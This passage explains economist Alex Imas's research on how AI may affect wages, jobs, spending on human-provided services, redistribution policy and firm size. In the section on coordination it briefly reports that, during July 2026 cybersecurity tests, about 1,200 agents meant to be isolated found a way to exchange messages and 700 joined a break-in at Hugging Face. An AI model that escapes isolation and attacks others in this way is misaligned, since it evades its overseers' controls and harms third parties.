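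The essay also discusses a model by Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy for the opposite reason. Young workers do the saving, so when their wages fall, they save less and the country has less to invest. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. The two dangers can't apply at the same time, because one requires too much saving and the other too little.

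Imas's preferred remedy in both cases is a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like Alaska's. It would pay every citizen a share of the income from capital. People could not sell their stakes, because otherwise some would cash out and end up with neither wages nor capital. Benzell pointed out that a fund that paid out only in retirement might lower spending now and fail to fix weak demand.

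### What will be scarce?

The growth essay explains why the economy probably won't collapse, but not what people would do for a living. Imas took up that question in *What will be scarce?*, published in spring 2026. He opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its stores with more automation and fewer workers. The company then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas, evidently because customers wanted something besides coffee.

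Imas expects a similar change across rich economies as AI makes standard goods cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheaper, so families had more money for other things, and workers moved into the industries that produced those things. Imas thinks the money that AI saves people will go disproportionately to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. His examples include nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and tailoring.

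The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 20 on relational goods, with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income rises 10% to 110, its relational spending rises 15% to 23. The relational share goes from 20% to 20.9%. That is a small change, but it adds up. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5 and income quadrupled, the share would double to 40%. (It couldn't stay there forever, since the share would reach 100% when income had grown 25-fold.)

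Imas relies on a 2021 study by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri for evidence that income matters this much. They estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical shift between sectors, with changes in relative prices explaining the rest. American spending data also support this. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for things like in-person dining, entertainment and education.

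This supports the idea that richer people buy more services, but it is weaker evidence that they want a human to provide those services. For most of the past century no machine could teach a class or nurse a patient, so anyone who wanted those services had to hire a person. The data cannot show what people will choose when a machine does the job equally well.

Imas's experiments address that question more directly. He and Kristóf Madarász studied superiority-seeking, the desire for what others want and can't have. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would not be allowed to buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it was not a sign of the product's quality. Imas argues that this kind of desire has no natural limit, because people can always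 compare themselves with someone else.

In another experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid on art prints and varied how much AI had contributed to the work. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas and Mandel think people see AI art as something AI could always make again.

These results explain why someone might pay extra for a unique painting, but most of the jobs on Imas's list don't offer anything exclusive. Patients do not usually value a nurse because other patients can't have one. Imas told Lichtenberg that the focus on art and performers was a red herring, and that people value Starbucks workers out of "a basic desire for socialization." That may well be true, but it is a different motive from superiority-seeking, and neither experiment tested it. They also did not test whether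 the desire for exclusive things grows with income, which the theory requires. Imas told Benzell and Fradkin that he was conjecturing that such desires can never be satisfied.

### Trammell's objection, and who gets the gains

The most serious objection comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who wrote an earlier essay on whether human labor could become a luxury. In a comment on *What will be scarce?*, he argued that Imas's model assumes a fixed set of products, but AI will also invent new ones, and spending on those may replace spending on human labor. Trammell and Imas gave a joint interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026.

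In the example above, the family's relational spending rose from 20 to 23. If the family instead spends 3 of that on a new AI-made game, relational spending returns to 20 and its share of the larger income falls to 18.2%, even though the family's taste for human company hasn't changed.

Trammell thinks history supports this. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and societies are now hundreds of times richer, yet almost none of total spending goes to performers. The money went to recordings, films and other inventions instead. For the same reason, Trammell doubts that we can predict much about the future from the habits of today's billionaires, which Imas cites as evidence. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income might have spent a lot on servants and musicians, but that would be a poor guide to how an American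 on $40,000 spends money in 2026.

In the essay, Imas replies to several points in Trammell's earlier work. He says Trammell is asking what happens to the labor share in the very long run, while he is asking where spending and jobs will go as AI makes standard goods cheap. He concedes that the labor share may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also argues that craftsmen lost out to factories because most families were too poor to turn down a cheap shirt or chair, and that this could change once everybody can easily afford the basics. He adds that human services include much more than performance and already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

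The last reply is the best one. Performers are a tiny part of what people pay other people to do, and jobs in education and care have not disappeared the way the court musician's did. But none of the replies deals with new products. Imas relied on them himself in his essay on growth, where he suggested that AI companions, virtual reality and life extension might keep wealthy owners spending. Those products would help prevent a collapse in demand, but Trammell expects them to draw money away from human workers, so Imas has less reason to assume that the spending will create jobs.

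A reader of the same essay raised a simpler objection, that Imas assumes ordinary people will share in the gains from AI. The reader thought this more likely in Europe than in the United States. Cheaper goods do not help someone who has lost all their income. If the gains went mostly to owners, the relational sector could still grow, but its workers would depend on what a few rich people wanted. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay that calls Imas's case the most careful one available, warns that voters shut out of a booming economy might stop the boom.

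Imas's answer is mostly the wealth fund from his earlier essay, since the theory of the relational sector doesn't guarantee that people will have money to spend. He also limits his optimism to rich countries. Poorer countries that make standard goods for export could lose their main source of income before they are wealthy enough to support a large relational sector.

Even in rich countries, a lot depends on how quickly the change happens. Telephone operators lost their jobs to automation over about 20 years, and a substantial number still ended up unemployed or underemployed, Imas said at Chicago Booth. He is most concerned about truck drivers and warehouse workers, because their jobs consist of relatively few tasks and are therefore easier to automate completely. They may not be able to wait for demand for therapists and teachers to grow, and they may not want those jobs. Economists can't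 yet say how long the adjustment would take; "there is no speed in any of our models," Imas said.

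## Research at Google DeepMind since May 2026

Imas announced his move to Google DeepMind on X on May 8, 2026. As Director of AGI Economics, he joined DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's team to study how advanced AI could change labor markets, institutions and the distribution of wealth, according to Blockchain News. In January, Business Today (2026) had reported that DeepMind was hiring a Chief AGI Economist in London to study, among other things, "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources." By June, Imas described himself as on leave from his Chicago professorship.

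The job raises a question about independence, because Google sells AI and now pays Imas to study whether AI will hurt workers. A company can influence research by choosing which questions its economists work on and which findings it releases, even if it never changes their results. Outsiders can check a theoretical model because its assumptions and mathematics are published. A ranking of policies is harder to check because it depends on judgment, and outsiders can't check unpublished studies at all.

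### No sign yet of mass job losses

In June, Imas told Patel there was no real evidence that AI had caused mass unemployment. He cited the Budget Lab at Yale, whose latest report showed so little that "you really have to squint to see anything happening." Hiring of junior software developers had fallen somewhat below its earlier trend, but demand for senior engineers had, if anything, increased.

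Part of his explanation is that AI usually automates only some of a job's tasks. Suppose it lets one engineer do the work of two, and the price of software falls by half. The industry then needs 50% more engineers if customers buy three times as much software, but 40% fewer if they buy only 20% more. Economists mostly don't know which case applies, because they have little data on how demand responds to prices. Imas wants "a Manhattan Project for data" to find out, and to track which jobs are appearing and disappearing.

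He also worried that layoffs could become fashionable. If investors start to think that a company with no layoffs is behind on AI, companies may cut staff to look modern, even if the cuts leave them worse off. Their competitors would then feel pressure to do the same. Layoffs would also become weaker evidence of what AI can do, since a company blaming AI for a layoff doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do the work.

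Imas thinks slow job losses could be worse politically than fast ones. A sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency, and governments showed during the pandemic that they can spend quickly in an emergency. If people instead drifted into worse-paid jobs over 20 years, there might never be a moment when the government had to act.

### Sharing the gains

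A month later, Imas and Julian Jacobs, an economist at DeepMind, took up the policy question in *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026). The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, where the company publishes essays on AGI. They evaluate eleven policies by four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, how well it protects their welfare, how feasible it is, and whether it would hold up across different economic scenarios.

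These criteria can conflict. Imas told Patel he worries that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would leave people who can no longer earn a living "at the mercy of the elected official for basic needs." Universal basic capital would instead give them shares, which are harder to take away because people own them. But shares would do little for someone who loses a job in six months, and the government would have to guess which companies will matter. Imas therefore expects countries to combine several policies.

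A negative income tax would work faster. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and takes 50 cents of each dollar they earn. Someone who earns $10,000 ends up with $12,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $17,000. At $24,000 the payment and the tax cancel out, and people who earn more than that pay in. If a worker's pay fell from $40,000 to $10,000, their income after tax would fall from $32,000 to $17,000, so the tax would absorb half of the loss. Imas likes that the protection starts the day the law passes, but a later government could repeal it.

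A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends making the negative income tax the core of a "least regret" strategy, supported by targeted industrial policy. Regret here means how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice for the situation that arises. The tax does well by this standard because it pays out little if most people keep their earnings and automatically pays out more if they don't. The paper uses multiple AI agents to compare 24 policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy without human work. The agents can apply the same criteria to every policy, but their scores are closer to organized opinion than to evidence because nobody has data on an economy without work.

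The tax also needs a source of revenue. In the example above, if everybody's earnings fell below $24,000, nobody would pay in. Trammell told Patel that governments should decide separately how to raise money and how to hand it out. They could, for instance, tax consumption broadly, use the money to buy shares in AI companies, and give everyone some of the shares.

How much redistribution a country needs will depend on who captures the gains from AI. Imas compared electricity, where most of the benefit went to the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of it. If AI turns out like electricity, people could share in the gains by owning a broad stock index, and so could a country like Nigeria that has no AI industry. Imas thinks freely available models make this more likely, provided they stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. But Trammell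 pointed out that closer competition leaves AI companies less room to slow down for safety. He would prefer a clear leader whose shares are widely owned.

Patel raised the harder problem that a few people who want wealth for its own sake could save more than everyone else, eventually own most of the economy, and have little use for human workers. Imas replied that rich people have historically wanted admiration and ended up spending their money. He had no answer when Patel said that a few exceptions would be enough.

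### Competence, coordination and the size of firms

In his most ambitious DeepMind project so far, Imas worked with Legg and the economist Andrew Koh to try to explain why AI has improved so quickly while the economy has changed so little. They introduced the project in an essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026). *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents the full model. They argue that most tests measure one AI system working alone, whereas competition in the economy is between organizations.

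Their model separates competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion regardless of firm size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

In their main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Firms need both skills, so the model combines the average scores in a way that penalizes weakness. A coder's competence is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. In a firm with m members and average coordination c, each member produces

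competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from coordinating with more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per member peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. Coders and writers have a coordination score c of 0.75, so their output per member peaks at 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 members.

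Six coders working together produce 5.0 units each (1.8 × 4.48 × 0.615), compared with 3.6 if they work alone and 4.8 in a firm of twelve. Three coders and three writers working together produce 13.8 each (5 × 4.48 × 0.615), even though no one's individual skills have improved. At a price of 0.30 a unit, a coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining different skills "mosaic intelligence," and it explains why a team of people can beat an AI that outscores each of them individually.

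The example also includes two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Adding one coordinator to a team of six raises the best team size to seven and the firm's output from about 83 to 91. A coordinator earns 2.41, although she would score lowest on any test of individual skill.

As coordination improves, the best firm size rises slowly and then very quickly, from about 16 at a coordination score of 0.9 to 174 at 0.99 and 1,749 at 0.999. Above a score of 1 there is no best size, because the last term in the formula grows with the firm. With competence of 1 and coordination of 0.95, output per member falls from 4.5 in a firm of 100 to 3.6 in a firm of 10,000, but with coordination of 1.05 it rises from 7.1 to 9.1. When coordination is above 1, a larger firm always outperforms a smaller one, and only the size of the market limits its growth.

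Human organizations stay below 1 because people have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of an AI model could avoid these problems because they share the same knowledge, can pass on their work in full, and can pursue the same goal. Today's agents mostly don't avoid them. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and other work in which adding agents gave about half the benefit of letting one agent think for longer.

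Another of their examples is more ambiguous. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. But the agents coordinated rather well on something nobody wanted, and a single score for coordination can't show both how well agents work together and whether they are doing what they were assigned.

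### Four kinds of advanced AI

The model has four regimes, defined by whether AI beats people at tasks and whether its coordination exceeds 1. In the example, a copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and a person who doesn't work has an alternative worth 0.25. Firms can sell in a "deep" market, where buyers take any quantity at the going price, or in a niche market with limited demand. Imas and colleagues stress that the results are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts.

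| Regime | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | All work, pay 4.15 | All work, pay 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but no better than the best people | At least the human average, but below 1 | All work, pay 2.90 | All work, pay 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone | No higher than 1 | All work, pay 0.39 | All work, pay 0.48 |
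| Supercooperative AI | Not better than the best people at every task | Above 1 | All work | Some lose their jobs |
| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Better than everyone | Above 1 and better than everyone | All work | All lose their jobs |

Minimal AGI lowers pay, but no one loses a job. By the formula above, seven copies with average human abilities produce about 4.9 each, so an AI firm can make a unit of output for about 0.20. Competition pulls the price in the deep market down from 0.30 to around that level. Human teams still produce far more per member, but their output sells for less. A coder's pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, but it still buys about 14 units of output because the price has fallen too. The pay cut therefore hurts workers mainly when they spend on things that AI has not made cheaper, such as rent.

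Supercompetent AI changes which people are valuable. AI firms still work best with about seven copies of the AI, so a person who helps the copies coordinate is worth more as each copy becomes more productive. These coordinators work with AI in the deep market and earn more than coders and writers, who move to the niche market.

Once AI becomes supercooperative, it makes the coordinators redundant, and a single giant AI firm takes over the deep market as that market grows. The change can reinforce itself because larger firms benefit more from good coordination. If AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm replaces people with AI, which raises its average coordination and lets it grow further. Coders and writers keep their jobs in the niche market even with ASI, because they can still be worth hiring at low enough wages. Imas and colleagues make this claim only for AI that has just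 reached the ASI threshold, and do not consider what happens to jobs if it keeps improving.

Imas and colleagues assume that every firm in the model, including the giant one, breaks even, because an outsider could always offer a better arrangement and replace it. A real company that supplied an entire market could raise its prices, so the model can't show how much of the gain the company would keep. This gap is significant because the research comes from a company competing to build this kind of AI.

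Levine (2026), who was working at DeepMind, described two other ways AI could affect firm size. AI agents could make contracts so quick to negotiate that specialists find it easier to run their own firms, while better data processing could make central planning easier. The coordination model deals with what happens inside firms. If agents could work together just as well through contracts, they would have less reason to belong to the same company, and the giant firm might never appear.

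### Will wages fall before jobs disappear?

In a Substack note in November 2026, Imas concluded from the project that researchers should track how well AI agents coordinate, and that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. The second conclusion is based on the results in the table, where coders and writers earn about 90% less in the economy with supercompetent AI than in the one without AI, but all of them still have jobs.

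But that order depends on how much people get from not working. When Imas and colleagues raise that value from 0.25 to 1, jobs disappear instead. In one case, people and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its coders and writers as AI improves at coding and writing. In the other, they work in separate firms, and AI improves at coordination. A human team produces 13.8 per person at a wage of 1, and an AI copy also costs 1. At a coordination score of 0.80, each copy produces about 12.2, so human firms survive. Near 0.85, output per copy passes 13.8, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

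This happens well below a coordination score of 1, so sudden job losses don't require supercooperative AI. The drop is so sharp partly because all the workers in the example have the same productivity and the same alternative to working. Real workers differ in both, which would probably spread the losses out.

The model fits the economy Imas and colleagues describe in 2026, with leaner startups, steady or rising demand for experienced managers and no large effect on employment. Other explanations also fit this description. Imas told Patel that licensing rules and the need for someone to take responsibility keep people employed in fields like law, whatever AI can do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether industries change most where agents have become better at working together.

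A negative income tax could also shift some of the losses from wages to employment. With the 50% rate from the earlier example, a job would have to pay 0.50 to match an untaxed alternative worth 0.25, such as caring for one's own children. Both groups earn less than 0.50 alongside supercompetent AI, so some people would probably stop working. Wages might then fall less than the model predicts, and employment might fall more.
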